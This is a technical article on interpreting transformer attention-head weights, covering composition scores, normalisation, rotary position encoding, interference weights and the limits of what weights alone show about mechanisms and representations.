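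For example, they found that head 4.7 in GPT-2 small has unusually high kernels with many earlier and later heads. It attends almost entirely to its own position, so it can pass on whatever is already there. Its matches are well above the random level but not specific to any one head.

Better controls preserve more of the trained model:

| Control | What it preserves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
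| Random matrices | The matrices' dimensions | Ignores everything training did |
| Rotated copies of a head | How strongly it weights its directions | Moves them out of the part of the stream that heads share |
| Shuffled heads from the same layers | Strengths and shared directions | The substitutes may have real connections too |
| Untrained model | The architecture and starting weights | Can't separate a specific match from general effects of training |

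Rotated copies suit the composition score because its chance spread depends on how evenly a head distributes its strength, which rotation preserves. They don't correct for crowding, since a rotation over the whole stream still gives an average squared score of 1/d. Rotating only within the directions that the stream mainly uses could address this. The study of verbalizable representations in Claude also uses a rotated control.

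Shuffling replaces one or both heads with others from the same layers. Staying within the same layers matters because, in GPT-2 small, the norms of QK matrices fall with depth while those of OV matrices rise. V-composition scores also tend to be lower where the norms in the denominator are larger (rank correlation −0.39). Two layers of 12 heads contain only 144 pairs, so shuffling can't show that any pair is rarer than one in 144. If the earlier layer really feeds many later heads, shuffling will also hide that.

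A comparison with untrained weights tests only whether the architecture produces an effect without training. Elhage and colleagues ran the eigenvalue test on untrained weights and found roughly the pattern expected of random matrices, so the architecture alone doesn't produce the mostly positive eigenvalues of copying heads.

To check whether MAPS only picks up similarities between token embeddings, Elhelo and Geva kept the trained embeddings but replaced each layer's OV matrices with random ones whose entries had the same mean and standard deviation. In GPT-2 xl, 5 of these matrices passed the test for implementing a relation, compared with 250 of the 1,200 trained heads. None passed in the five other models. This rules out the embeddings as the main explanation, but a trained head's general shape could still have some effect, because independent random entries don't reproduce the 64-dimensional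 bottleneck of a real head.

### Searching through thousands of pairs

A researcher who searches a whole model also needs to allow for the number of comparisons. GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of an earlier and a later head, which makes 28,512 comparisons across the three kinds of composition. If none of the pairs were connected, a threshold that random pairs exceed 5% of the time would flag about 1,400 of these comparisons. To keep the chance of any false alarm below 5%, the simplest correction requires a score that a random pair would reach less than once in 570,000 cases. Dividing each earlier head into 64 directions raises the number of comparisons to 1.8 million.

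That correction may be too strict, since scores that involve the same head aren't independent. An alternative is to rotate all the heads, record the highest score anywhere in the model, and repeat this many times. An observed score is then surprising if it exceeds nearly all of those maxima. A pair that earlier interventions singled out needs less correction.

Subtracting the average random score, as Elhage and colleagues did for their figure, doesn't solve this problem, because it shows how far a score lies above the average but not how often chance would produce a gap that large. They also wrote that most heads compose much less than random matrices do. That remark accompanied the faulty figure, so it may not hold for the intended score. If it does, a score near the random average could already be high for a trained model. Yamagiwa and colleagues' diagrams of a two-layer model set anything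 below the random average to zero, so they would not show heads composing less than random matrices do.

### The projection kernel against the composition score

Yamagiwa and colleagues' kernel removes one source of noise by ignoring how strongly a head weights its directions. In the two-layer model, the kernel's value was high only between each of the two previous-token heads and the strongest induction head. The composition score was high for just one of those two pairs, and was also relatively high for many other pairs.

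For GPT-2 small, they tested whether the highest-scoring pairs contain heads with known functions. They labelled 36 of the 144 heads according to the indirect-object circuit, with some changes, and ranked all 9,504 pairs by each measure, including two general measures of matrix similarity for comparison. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 would mean that all the labelled heads come first.

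| Measure | Output to queries | Output to keys | Output to values | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection kernel | 0.446 | 0.451 | 0.289 | 0.395 |
| Composition score | 0.227 | 0.352 | 0.215 | 0.265 |
| Linear CKA | 0.337 | 0.323 | 0.409 | 0.356 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.328 | 0.269 | 0.428 | 0.342 |

Since a quarter of the heads have labels, a random ranking should get roughly 0.25. The composition score is useful for keys but no better than chance for queries and values. The kernel does much better for queries and keys, though both general measures beat it for values. The kernel also averaged higher than the composition score in two other small models, with 0.268 against 0.141 in BLOOM-560M and 0.251 against 0.190 in Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct.

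Across all pairs in GPT-2 small, the kernel and the composition score largely agree, with rank correlations between 0.84 and 0.89. Among pairs in the top 3% on either measure, the correlations fall to between −0.25 and 0.19. Some of this drop comes from the selection itself, because a pair can enter that group by scoring highly on only one measure. Still, researchers usually examine only the top of the list, so the choice of measure would greatly change which pairs they examine.

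The test rewards agreement with one known circuit, so a measure would lose points for finding a real connection between two unlabelled heads. The kernel's 30 strongest links of each kind still leave out some known connections into the S-inhibition heads. The kernel also dilutes narrow channels, so a channel two dimensions wide would raise its value only from 5.3 to about 7.0. Because it ignores strength, it counts a direction that a head barely uses as much as the head's strongest one.

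### A weak alignment with a large effect

Low alignment can also accompany a large causal effect, as Busigin and Pinter found when they studied how Llama-2-7B recognises words split across tokens. They split single-token words in two, such as "poor" into "po" and "or", and compared the model's late representation of the split word with its representation of the intact one. The cosine similarity is 0.91 for "po" + "or", so the model recognises "poor", but only 0.48 for "err" + "or" compared with "error".

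"Poor" and "error" both end in "or", so at that position the model can get information about which word it is only through attention. Busigin and Pinter took the output of layer 1's attention (the second layer) at "or" in "poor" and inserted it at "or" in "error". Over 6,409 such pairs, this closed 53% of the gap between the failed word's similarity to the inserted word and the successful split's similarity to it, compared with 8% when the output came from an unrelated word. The insertion also raised the share of cases in which the model's top next-token prediction matched the one for the intact word, from 3.5% to 27.6%.

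Three heads accounted for most of the effect. Head 27 alone closed 17% of the gap, and heads 24 and 28 together closed 7%, but all three at once closed 39%. Yet their outputs had an average cosine similarity of only 0.053 with the embedding of the intact word, compared with −0.01 for the layer's other heads. For a random vector in 4,096 dimensions, the cosine similarity would average zero, with typical deviations of 0.016, so the alignment is consistent but tiny. At a cosine of 0.053, only about 0.3% of an output's squared length lies along the word's embedding.

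A cosine cutoff of 0.1 would have excluded all three heads. Busigin and Pinter describe the outputs as a small nudge that the MLP in the same layer combines with the embedding of "or" to build the word. Success also correlates moderately with how far the outputs point towards the word's embedding (rank correlation 0.52).

But the experiment doesn't show that the aligned 0.3% causes the effect, because the researchers inserted each head's whole output. The MLP may read the information from the other 99.7%, in directions that don't resemble the final word. Inserting only the part that points towards the word would show how much of the effect remains without the rest. The similarity also concerns the heads' outputs, not their weights, so it isn't directly comparable to a composition score.

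## Does an alignment in the weights operate on real inputs?

Two sets of weights can match far better than chance without the match having any effect when the model runs. The softmax, the attention pattern, the normalisation of the residual stream, the positional encoding and any intervening layers can each cancel, shrink or redirect its effect.

### What the softmax cancels

Adding the same amount c to every position's score leaves the attention pattern unchanged, because the factor e^c cancels:

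e^(s_ij + c) / Σ_m e^(s_im + c) = e^(s_ij) / Σ_m e^(s_im)

In the example "Mary smiled and", an earlier head writes 5u at "Mary", which makes the keys 5, 0 and 0. If a second head writes 10u at every token, the keys become 15, 10 and 10, and "Mary" still gets 98.7% of the attention. Both heads write in exactly the direction W_K reads, so both have a K-composition score of 1, but removing the second head would not change the attention pattern.

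A contribution at a single position can also matter very little. If that position has a share A of the attention, removing a contribution c from its score changes the share to

A′ = A e^(−c) / (1 − A + A e^(−c))

For c = 2, the effect depends heavily on the share the position started with:

| Share before | Share after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.14% | 0.9 |
| 50% | 11.9% | 38.1 |
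| 99.9% | 99.3% | 0.6 |

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) derive an equivalent formula in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. They add that even a large shift in attention does not change the output if the positions that gain and lose attention would contribute the same thing.

To account for the cancellation, one can subtract each contribution's average over positions, or measure how much it varies between them, as Chen and colleagues did. Both methods require running the model on text, because one can't tell from the weights whether a head writes along u everywhere or only at names.

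### Values at positions the head ignores

The head gives "smiled" 0.7% of its attention, so it adds only 0.7% of that token's vector W_OV x to the output, however strongly the value weights respond. Turner and colleagues' measure of an OV entry's effect on the predictions grows with the square of the attention. By this measure, an entry at 1% attention has a ten-thousandth of the effect it would have at full attention, other things being equal.

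Heads can often attend mainly to the first token. The induction heads in Elhage and colleagues' model do this when there is nothing to copy. *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention* (2026) analyses such attention as a way for a head to switch off for some queries. For those queries, the head's OV entries for all other tokens have little effect on its output.

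We can correct for this by weighting each OV entry by the head's actual attention. Elhelo and Geva's tests suggest the correction is often small, because their weight-based scores usually predicted a head's output under normal attention. We can't identify the exceptions, such as heads that extract a word's last letter, from the OV matrix alone.

### Normalisation

Nearly all large language models normalise the residual stream before a head reads it. The usual method, LayerNorm, computes

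LN(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ) / σ + β

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the stream's coordinates, γ and β are learned vectors, and ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. A common variant, RMSNorm, doesn't subtract the mean.

Most of this can be folded into the weights, as Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) explain in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. For the key weights, we multiply each column of W_K by the matching entry of γ, then subtract from every row its own average. This gives a new matrix W′_K, and the key becomes

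k_j = W′_K x_j / σ_j + W_K β

The second term is the same at every position, so the softmax cancels it. Folding is exact, and a composition score computed without it uses the wrong directions. But folding can't remove the division by σ_j, which depends on everything else in the stream at that position.

For example, suppose an earlier head writes 5u at two names, but other components have written more at the second. As a result, σ is 2 at the first name and 4 at the second, so the keys are 2.5 and 1.25. With a query of 1, the first name gets 3.5 times as much attention as the second, although the earlier head wrote the same vector at both. Baroni and colleagues point out that this scale lets each component affect almost every later one. So a head with a composition score of zero can weaken another head's signal by increasing the stream's norm.

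Researchers usually fix σ at its value on the text they are studying. Baroni and colleagues tested this approximation on the direct effects of GPT-2 small's heads on the predictions. For 1,000 passages, they compared estimates that used a fixed σ with the true effects, which they calculated by subtracting a head's output from the final stream and normalising again. The estimates differed from the true effects by an average of 49% of the true effect's size. This error comes from the final normalisation, so the error for queries and keys could be larger or smaller.

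A more drastic remedy is to remove the division from the model. They replaced σ with a fixed average in one normalisation step at a time, and trained the model a little further after each replacement. In four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters, this raised the loss by 0.03 to 0.10 nats on text from The Pile, excluding passages with tokens absent from the training text. The error in the direct effects fell to zero. On the unfiltered text, the largest model became severely overconfident on a few passages, and longer training did not close the remaining gap in loss. The edited models are only similar to the originals, so findings about their weights may not apply exactly to the original models.

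### Rotary position encoding

Many models newer than GPT-2, including Llama 3 and Gemma, use rotary position encoding. The head splits each query and key into pairs of coordinates and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. The two rotations combine into one that depends only on the distance between the tokens:

score = x_i^T W_Q^T R_(j−i) W_K x_j / √d

Each distance therefore has its own QK matrix, W_Q^T R_(j−i) W_K. The first pair of coordinates rotates by 1 radian per token and the last by roughly 1/10,000 of a radian. The table shows how well a query and key that are identical before rotation match afterwards, in pairs that rotate at different speeds:

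| Rotation per token | 1 token apart | 3 apart | 100 apart | 1,000 apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 radian | 0.54 | −0.99 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| 0.01 radians | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.54 | −0.84 |
| 0.0001 radians | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If we leave out the rotary position encoding and find a strong match between query and key weights in a pair of dimensions that rotates quickly, the head may actually attend less to a matching token three positions away. A match in a slowly rotating pair holds over long distances.

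*Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (Barbero, Vitvitskyi et al., 2024) found that Gemma 7B relies mostly on slow pairs. The length of the queries and keys within a pair limits how much that pair can add to a score, and they were much longer on average in slow pairs. The measurement used only ten Shakespeare quotations, but the results for Llama 3.1 8B were consistent with it.

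Some heads in Gemma do use the fast pairs, and they attend by position alone. One in the first layer attends to the previous token. Barbero and colleagues show that such a head can work by having the same vector for all its keys and that vector rotated by one step for all its queries, so that queries and keys match best at a distance of one. A token table computed without the rotation would have nearly the same value in every entry, so it would not show that the head attends to the previous token.

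Calculating the match separately for every distance between tokens, as Bushnaq and colleagues do, is exact but produces many tables for each head. *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention* shows that a single rotation can't generally replace the different rotations for each distance, even for texts of a fixed length.

Some models rotate only part of each query and key, which *AdaRoPE* (2026) describes as setting the rotation speed of the other pairs to zero. According to *Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models* (2025), the unrotated part matches content regardless of position, so it has a single QK matrix that we can read as before. Barbero and colleagues report that removing the rotation from the slowest pairs improved performance in 2-billion-parameter models, so making part of a head easier to read needn't make the model worse.

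Ignoring the rotation may also be good enough for a particular head. Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, which studies how misleading passages change a model's answers to multiple-choice questions. When they removed the rotation from five heads in four open models, the option that got the most attention stayed the same on 94% to 100% of prompts. These heads choose between options by content, so we shouldn't expect the same result for heads that search by position.

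### Normalised queries and shared keys

Some current models also normalise each query and key after multiplying by W_Q and W_K, so only a key's direction affects its match with a query. Suppose an earlier head contributes (3, 0) to a key and nothing else contributes. Scaled to length 1, the key is (1, 0), and it would be the same if the head contributed (6, 0). If another component adds (0, 4) to the original (3, 0), the normalised key becomes (0.6, 0.8), and its dot product with a query of (1, 0) falls from 1 to 0.6. The effect of one component's output therefore depends on what other components add to the same key, even when their contributions are orthogonal to the query.

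The remedy resembles the one for LayerNorm. Sun and colleagues include the learned scaling factors in W_Q and W_K, and fix the lengths of queries and keys at the values they observed on each prompt. This keeps the score a simple product, but the result applies only to the prompts on which they measured the lengths.

In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one set of keys. In the notation of *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026), query head h uses the keys of group g. Without position encoding, the head's QK matrix is W_Q(h)^T W_K(g), the product of its own query weights and the group's key weights. If an earlier head's output matches W_K(g), the match holds for every query head in the group, so we can't tell from the match alone which of them uses the information.

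Using the full product instead of W_K(g) helps, because the query weights still differ between heads. For interventions, Sun and colleagues compute separate keys for the heads they want to test and leave the shared keys in place for the rest of the group. This isolates one head's behavior, which editing the shared weight matrix could not do.

### Entries that come from overlap

A model in superposition stores more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap, and weights that respond to one feature also respond to others. Take the earlier directions p ("a person comes next"), f ("first name") and c ("city"), with f · c = 0.6. If a head only needs to match p with f, its QK matrix could be p f^T. But its entry for p and c is then

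p^T (p f^T) c = f · c = 0.6

Because "first name" and "city" overlap, a feature table would suggest that the head attends to cities when the model predicts a person, even though training may never have favoured this link.

In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call such entries interference weights and consider two definitions. One compares the observed weights with those the model would have if it had enough dimensions for all its features. The other counts a weight as interference if removing it doesn't raise the loss.

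In one toy model from Olah and colleagues, the model has to reproduce 100 features after passing them through 20 dimensions. Ideally, each feature would connect only to itself, but the trained weights also connect it to others, which causes interference. In a second model trained from a different random start, the useful weights matched those of the first, but the interference weights were unrelated. In a more complicated toy model, useful and interference weights were of similar size, so no cutoff could separate them. Olah and colleagues describe the note as preliminary and ask readers to have low confidence in its claims.

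Turner and colleagues then demonstrated interference in a trained language model. The model has one layer, 2.9 million parameters and no normalisation, which let them write its connections as products of matrices. They expanded these into 331 million weights between tokens, positions, MLP features and predicted tokens, and gave each weight two scores. Effectiveness estimates how much the weight changes the predictions on real text, and helpfulness is how much removing it raises the loss.

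The token "IN", which occurs in words such as "ACETYLCHOLINE", has its largest direct weight to the prediction "utions". In the training text, "utions" never follows "IN", so any effect this weight has makes the prediction worse. Other paths usually outweigh it, and it is about a thousandth as effective as the token's most effective weights. When the researchers ranked the weights by effectiveness, "utions" dropped down the list, and the correct continuation "E" rose to second place, behind "T".

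Some large weights are helpful, though. The largest weights of a feature that responds to Chinese text predict parts of Chinese characters, and they are helpful. But a feature for the ends of words in French and other European languages has its largest weights to Arabic-script tokens, and those weights are ineffective or harmful.

Weights can also look important when a second path cancels their effect. One feature responds to newlines in computer code, and its largest positive input weights come from token positions. But the positions also reach it through attention, with nearly the opposite effect, so the two effects add up to a roughly constant amount. Whether the feature becomes active depends on attention to earlier code. The direct weights from spaces and other whitespace tokens mostly stop the feature from responding to those tokens.

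Ranking weights by effectiveness works well for choosing which to discard. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. Removing the smallest weights instead raised the loss much more. Nearly all of the most effective weights were helpful, but the middle of the ranking contained a mix of helpful and harmful ones.

The model is still hard to read with this remedy. In a random sample, 48% of weights were helpful on average, though some only negligibly. Keeping 90% of the total helpfulness would require about 2.4% of the weights, which is still more than twice the number of parameters in the original model. Effectiveness also depends on the text used to estimate it, which in this case was 537 million tokens. The researchers don't expect the full method to scale to frontier models. For QK weights, it requires further approximations, such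 as treating repeated uses of the same weight in a text as independent.

Interference weights may not always be safe to ignore. They are real connections, and Olah and colleagues mention the hypothesis that they help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. A weight that has no effect on ordinary text could matter on text constructed to activate it.

### Layers in between

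Virtual weights describe only the direct path between two heads, but layers in between can read the earlier head's output and write something else in response. Suppose an earlier head writes 5u, and an MLP in the next layer adds −5u + 5w in response, where w is perpendicular to u. The stream now contains 5w and no u. A later head whose keys read u receives nothing from the earlier head despite a K-composition score of 1 with it, while one whose keys read w receives the whole signal despite a score of 0.

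If the MLP responds linearly, a matrix A can describe what happens to the earlier head's output. Here A = I + (w − u)u^T, where I is the identity matrix, so A u = w. Putting A between the two heads' weights corrects both scores. Real MLPs aren't linear, so A can only approximate their effect.

Sun and colleagues used such a matrix to study persuasion. Their models answered four-option questions twice, once with a neutral sentence and once with a passage arguing for a wrong answer. The researchers then inserted each component's output from the neutral run into the misleading run. In each model, one or two "decision heads", which copy the option they attend to, did by far the most to restore the correct answer. In Llama-3 8B, restoring only the main head's attention pattern raised the probability of the correct answer by 42 percentage points, while restoring its whole output raised it by 47.

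The researchers next looked for what attracts this attention. They approximated each decision head's scores using one query direction and one key direction, u_k, chosen to reproduce the scores on real prompts. On new prompts, the approximation identified 64% to 83% of the head's three most-attended positions. To test whether the heads use u_k, they removed it from all keys and added a large amount of it to the key of one option. The models then chose that option 56% to 90% of the time, compared with 25% for random directions, which is the rate expected by chance.

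In a control experiment, they steered the values at the same option instead, while keeping attention fixed, and this never switched the answer to that option. Either the heads attended too weakly to the option for its values to matter, or their value weights don't turn this signal into an answer.

To find out where the signal comes from, the researchers changed the output of one earlier attention layer at a time. The strongest effects generally came from several layers before the decision heads, and the layers immediately before them mattered much less. They then asked whether the weights show the same pattern. For each earlier layer, they estimated a matrix A that gives the average effect of a small change in a head's output on what the decision layer reads at the same token. The estimate used 7,813 token positions from Wikipedia text and included the MLPs and normalisation along the way.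 With B = A W_OV for an earlier head, their composition score is

score = ‖u_k^T B‖ / ‖B‖

The square of this score is the share of B's squared strength that lies along u_k. The scores were highest several layers before the decision heads, in roughly the same layers that had the largest effects, and lower just before those heads.

This is encouraging evidence that one can trace alignment through intervening layers, but the agreement is only between broad groups of layers. All the reported scores include A, so they don't show how much A improves on a direct product of the weights. The matrix also describes small changes on average text, so it may not apply when a head's output is large or the text is unusual, as a misleading passage is. It follows a signal at only one token, so it misses anything that travels through another position.

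Interventions support the rest of the route. When the researchers held the decision heads' attention fixed, changes to the earlier layers had much less effect on the answers. They also trained a small correction to the decision heads' key weights, with two input directions per head. This raised accuracy on misleading prompts by 12 to 41 percentage points and preserved at least 95% of the answers to neutral ones. The same training on randomly chosen heads had almost no effect. So the decision heads' key weights affect answers on real prompts, but the researchers found these heads through interventions and used prompts to learn which direction their keys read.

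## Do the weights settle the mechanism, or what an earlier layer represents?

An alignment that is far above chance and active on ordinary text may still not settle the mechanism or what the earlier layer represents. Quite different weights can produce the same behavior, which limits what we can infer from any one matrix. A head can also read a direction that accompanies a property even though the earlier layer doesn't represent the property itself.

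### What can change in a head without changing what it does

Take any invertible 64-by-64 matrix A and replace a head's query and key weights with

W_Q′ = (A⁻¹)^T W_Q and W_K′ = A W_K

The QK matrix stays the same, because A cancels:

W_Q′^T W_K′ = W_Q^T A⁻¹ A W_K = W_QK

So every attention score also stays the same. Similarly, replacing W_V with B W_V and W_O with W_O B⁻¹, where B is a second invertible matrix, leaves W_OV unchanged. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, considers the case where A and B are rotations, and calls two models that differ in this way "literally the same model in every observable sense".

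A two-dimensional head shows how this changes the rows of W_K. Suppose the first row measures how much "first name" the stream contains and the second measures how much "city". In W_Q, the first row measures "a person comes next" and the second measures "a place comes next". Now let A have the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). The new first row of W_K measures "first name" plus "city", and the new second row of W_Q measures "a place comes next" minus "a person comes next". The table applies both versions to "Mary flew to Paris and thanked", using the feature activations from the earlier example.

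| | Original weights | Changed weights |
|---|---|---|
| Key at "Mary" | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Key at "Paris" | (1, 2) | (3, 2) |
| Query at "thanked" | (3, 0) | (3, −3) |
| Score for "Mary" | 6 | 6 |
| Score for "Paris" | 3 | 9 − 6 = 3 |

A single row of W_K is not a meaningful detector. Multiplying W_K by a suitable invertible matrix A can turn that row into any nonzero combination of the original rows, and a compensating change to W_Q keeps the head's attention exactly the same. In the example, the original first row looks like a first-name detector because it responds more to "Mary" than to "Paris", but the changed first row responds more to "Paris".

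Even the length of W_K u depends on A. In the example, changing A lengthens the key at "Paris" from 2.2 to 3.6 but leaves the length of the key at "Mary" at 2. The only thing about W_K u that stays fixed is whether it is zero. The weakest sense of "detects" should therefore require W_QK u to be large, rather than W_K u.

The subspace that W_K reads doesn't depend on A, and neither do W_QK, W_OV or their singular vectors. Composition scores and the projection kernel use only these, so A doesn't affect them. Bushnaq and colleagues' subcomponents also keep their input directions, because multiplying a term u_c v_c^T by A changes only u_c. Training could in principle favor some choices of A over others. For example, a penalty on large weights discourages choices that increase the combined size of the two matrices, but it doesn't favor one rotation over another, because rotations leave that size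 unchanged.

Rotary position encoding leaves much less freedom in the query and key weights. It puts a rotation R between queries and keys, so a change of basis A preserves the scores only if A⁻¹ R A = R at every distance. If each pair of coordinates rotates at its own speed, A can only rotate and rescale each pair separately. That leaves 64 free numbers for a 64-dimensional head instead of 4,096. In such a model, a pair of rows in W_K represents what the head matches at that pair's speed. Rotary encoding doesn't reduce the freedom in the value and output weights.

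Separately trained models also differ in the directions they use in the residual stream. McCann compared nine versions of Pythia-70M trained from different random starts. A sparse autoencoder trained on one version reconstructed another's activations worse than a constant guess. After a single rotation, fitted on one batch of text, it did nearly as well as on the model it was trained on. A direction that heads in one model detect as "first name" may therefore not correspond to any particular feature for heads in another. The rotation shows that the features correspond, but not that the models process them in the same way, and McCann hasn't tested it on models larger than 70 million parameters.

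### Bracket languages

None of these changes alters a head's mechanism. But models can also solve the same task with different mechanisms, as with the two algorithms for induction. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) examines how much the mechanisms can vary for sequences of balanced brackets, where "[()]" is valid and "([)]" is not. To predict a closing bracket, a model has to know which opening bracket it must close. The textbook method keeps a stack of unclosed brackets, and a head that followed this method would attend to the most recent unclosed bracket. Earlier studies had found heads with roughly this attention pattern.

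Wen and colleagues proved that a two-layer model doesn't need such a head. They assumed that the first layer outputs only each bracket's type and nesting depth. Let o and c be its outputs at an opening bracket and the matching closing bracket, and x and x′ its outputs at any two closing brackets. If the second layer's values all contribute something, perfect prediction at every length requires

(x − x′)^T W_QK (o − c) = 0

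This means that the gap between the head's scores for o and c is the same from whichever closing bracket it attends.

The proof uses the fact that inserting a matched pair such as "()" into a text shouldn't change which bracket has to close later. If the pair added anything to the head's output, thousands of inserted copies would outweigh everything else once the model normalises the result. The contributions of o and c must therefore cancel. For them to cancel at every closing bracket the head attends from, the gap between their scores must be constant. This condition is also sufficient for suitable first-layer outputs when a six-layer MLP follows the head.

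A head that attends equally to everything meets the condition, because its W_QK can simply be zero. Suppose each opening bracket contributes a vector b for its type and depth, and the matching closing bracket contributes the opposite vector. After "[([]", the contributions add up to

b([, 1) + b((, 2) + b([, 3) − b([, 3) = b([, 1) + b((, 2)

Only the unclosed brackets remain, and the MLP can find the deepest of them, "(". Someone who examined only this head's query and key weights would find nothing related to brackets, even though the model solves the task. Wen and colleagues trained models with attention fixed to be uniform, and these models reached over 99% accuracy.

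Another of their theorems is about weight matrices in general. Take a transformer with random weights that is wider than some target model and has four times as many layers. With high probability, we can make it approximate the target just by pruning it, that is, setting some of its weights to zero. About half the layers in the pruned model compute the target's function. The others pass their input along almost unchanged, and they can be anywhere in the model. Whichever matrix we pick, we can therefore prune the random model into two models that have the same pruned version of that matrix but compute different functions. So inspecting that matrix alone isn't enough to determine which function the model computes. The same reasoning seems to cover a pair of matrices, as long as both can be in layers that pass their input along, so a match between two layers' weights doesn't necessarily settle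 the function either.

That theorem only shows that such models exist, and nobody trains models by pruning random ones. The experiments show how much ordinary training leaves open. Wen and colleagues trained two-layer models with one head per layer from 40 random starts, on sequences of fewer than 28 brackets. All the models predicted closing brackets with at least 97% accuracy, but few had stack-like attention. To measure how much the second layer's attention varied, the researchers took the average squared distance between two models' patterns on one test sequence:

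| Models | Average variation |
|---|---|
| Standard training, with position encoding | 2.20 |
| Standard training, without position encoding | 2.27 |
| First layer restricted to type and depth | 0.24 |
| Random attention patterns | 2.85 |

The restricted models agree far more closely, so much of the variation may come from differences in what the first layer provides. This measure also covers attention patterns, not how much the models' overall algorithms differ.

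Tidy patterns can also mislead. When the researchers trained a four-layer model to output its input unchanged, the head in one layer attended to closing brackets and the head in another attended to particular bracket types. Neither pattern helps with copying, which a model can do without attention because the residual stream already contains each token.

Wen and colleagues limit their criticism to "myopic" interpretation, which examines parts of a model in isolation, and they name work by Dar and colleagues as an example. They say their results don't contradict studies of whole circuits in a particular model, such as the work on induction heads. Their theorem supports this distinction, since its condition concerns the product of W_QK with what an earlier layer writes. Models that violated the condition more did worse on sequences of 400 to 500 brackets, and training that reduced the violations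 improved accuracy there.

Examining both of a head's matrices also helps explain uniform attention. McCann analysed a two-layer model for a similar bracket task, in which one head has a QK matrix with a norm of only 0.37 and an OV matrix with a norm of 30.16. We would expect a head that counts to combine nearly uniform attention with a large output, and removing this head did more damage than removing any of the other seven. However, McCann had trained the model to report nesting depth, which made a counter likely, and used several methods besides reading the weights to identify the head's role.

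### Proving what a model does from its weights

The best evidence that weights can establish a model's behavior comes from an even simpler task, outputting the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. For *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 one-layer models on this task, each with one head and no MLP. The models' average accuracy is 99.92%.

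The token tables suggest a short explanation. In the QK table, one pair of singular directions is about 620 times stronger than the next. The query direction is nearly constant across tokens and the key direction increases with the number, so the head attends more to larger numbers whatever the last token is. Each step up in the number adds 1.236 to the score, which multiplies the attention by 3.4. In the OV table, each number's largest entry is on the diagonal, except for about the seven smallest numbers, so the head copies what it attends to.

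For the input 31, 30, 30, 30, the head gives 31 about 53.4% of its attention and the three 30s about 46.6% together. An average diagonal entry in the OV table is 21.7 higher than the others in its row, so the logit of 31 is about (0.534 − 0.466) × 21.7 ≈ 1.5 higher than the logit of 30. The answer is right, but a small irregularity in the weights could reverse it. To be certain about all inputs, we have to know how much the irregularities can change the logits.

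Gross and colleagues therefore wrote proofs that compute a guaranteed minimum accuracy from the weights. In an ordinary ablation, researchers replace the parts they can't explain with zeros or averages. A proof has to assume that those parts take the worst values possible. The simplest proof runs the model on all 16.8 million inputs. The others use the explanation to avoid most of that work:

| Proof | What it uses | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations (approx.) |
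|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing about the mechanism | 99.9% | 140 trillion |
| Cubic | The QK and OV tables, and the near-irrelevance of position | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Sub-cubic | Also that attention rises with the number | 70.2% | 2 million |
| Low-rank QK | Also that one pair of directions dominates the QK table | 67.5% | 4 million |

The cubic proof needs to check only sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. The researchers prove that if the model is right on all such sequences made from an input's numbers, it is right on that input.

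A strong guarantee alone isn't evidence of understanding, because brute force gives the strongest guarantee without any explanation. A proof supports an explanation when it is short and still gives a strong guarantee. Across the 151 models, the guarantee was usually stronger when the dominant pair of directions accounted for more of the QK table, so explanations that fit the weights better tended to give better proofs.

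The leftover parts of the weights are the main obstacle. The QK table is a product of the embedding, W_Q, W_K and the embedding again. Reducing the finished product to one pair of directions causes only a small error. But if we reduce each of the four matrices separately and assume that their errors combine in the worst way, the error bound becomes orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the proof guarantees nothing. The errors don't combine like that, but the researchers know of no way to show it except by multiplying the matrices out. They suspect that many networks have no short explanation for why such noise doesn't build up. Even with the finished product, a cruder bound on what the dominant pair leaves out reduces the guarantee from 67.5% to 28.4%.

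If noise from four matrices can ruin a proof about a one-layer model, proofs for models with dozens of layers and MLPs will need something better than worst-case assumptions. Gross and colleagues suggest arguments about typical errors instead, though these would not be strict guarantees. Their task was also favorable, because all 151 models learned the same solution, while the bracket models differed widely. How much we can learn from one model's weights about others trained on the same task therefore depends on the task and the architecture.

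### Does being read make something a representation?

Suppose we do know the mechanism, and a later head reads what an earlier layer writes along u. Does the earlier layer then represent whatever u accompanies? Machine-learning researchers often call any internal activation a representation, which makes the question trivial. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, uses a stricter sense from cognitive science, in which representations explain why a system succeeds or fails, and proposes three criteria:

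- **Information:** the activations carry information about the property. To test this, train a probe to predict the property from activations on new inputs.
- **Use:** the system uses this information for its task. To test this, remove the information, leave everything else intact, and see whether the output gets worse in the expected way.
- **Misrepresentation:** the activations can be wrong about the property. To test this, correct them on an input where the model fails, and see whether the output improves.

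Harding imagines BERT judging "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical. If BERT does so because it represents "waltzes" as a verb, then changing the activation to indicate a noun should make BERT rate the sentence as more grammatical.

An alignment in the weights supports these criteria unequally:

| Criterion | What the alignment contributes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Little, unless we can trace u back to particular tokens | When the earlier layer writes u |
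| Use | A route by which the head can read u | Whether the route matters for the task |
| Misrepresentation | Nothing | A standard for when u is wrong |

We usually can't tell from the weights when the earlier layer writes u. The previous-token head is an exception, because we know from its weights what its output contains.

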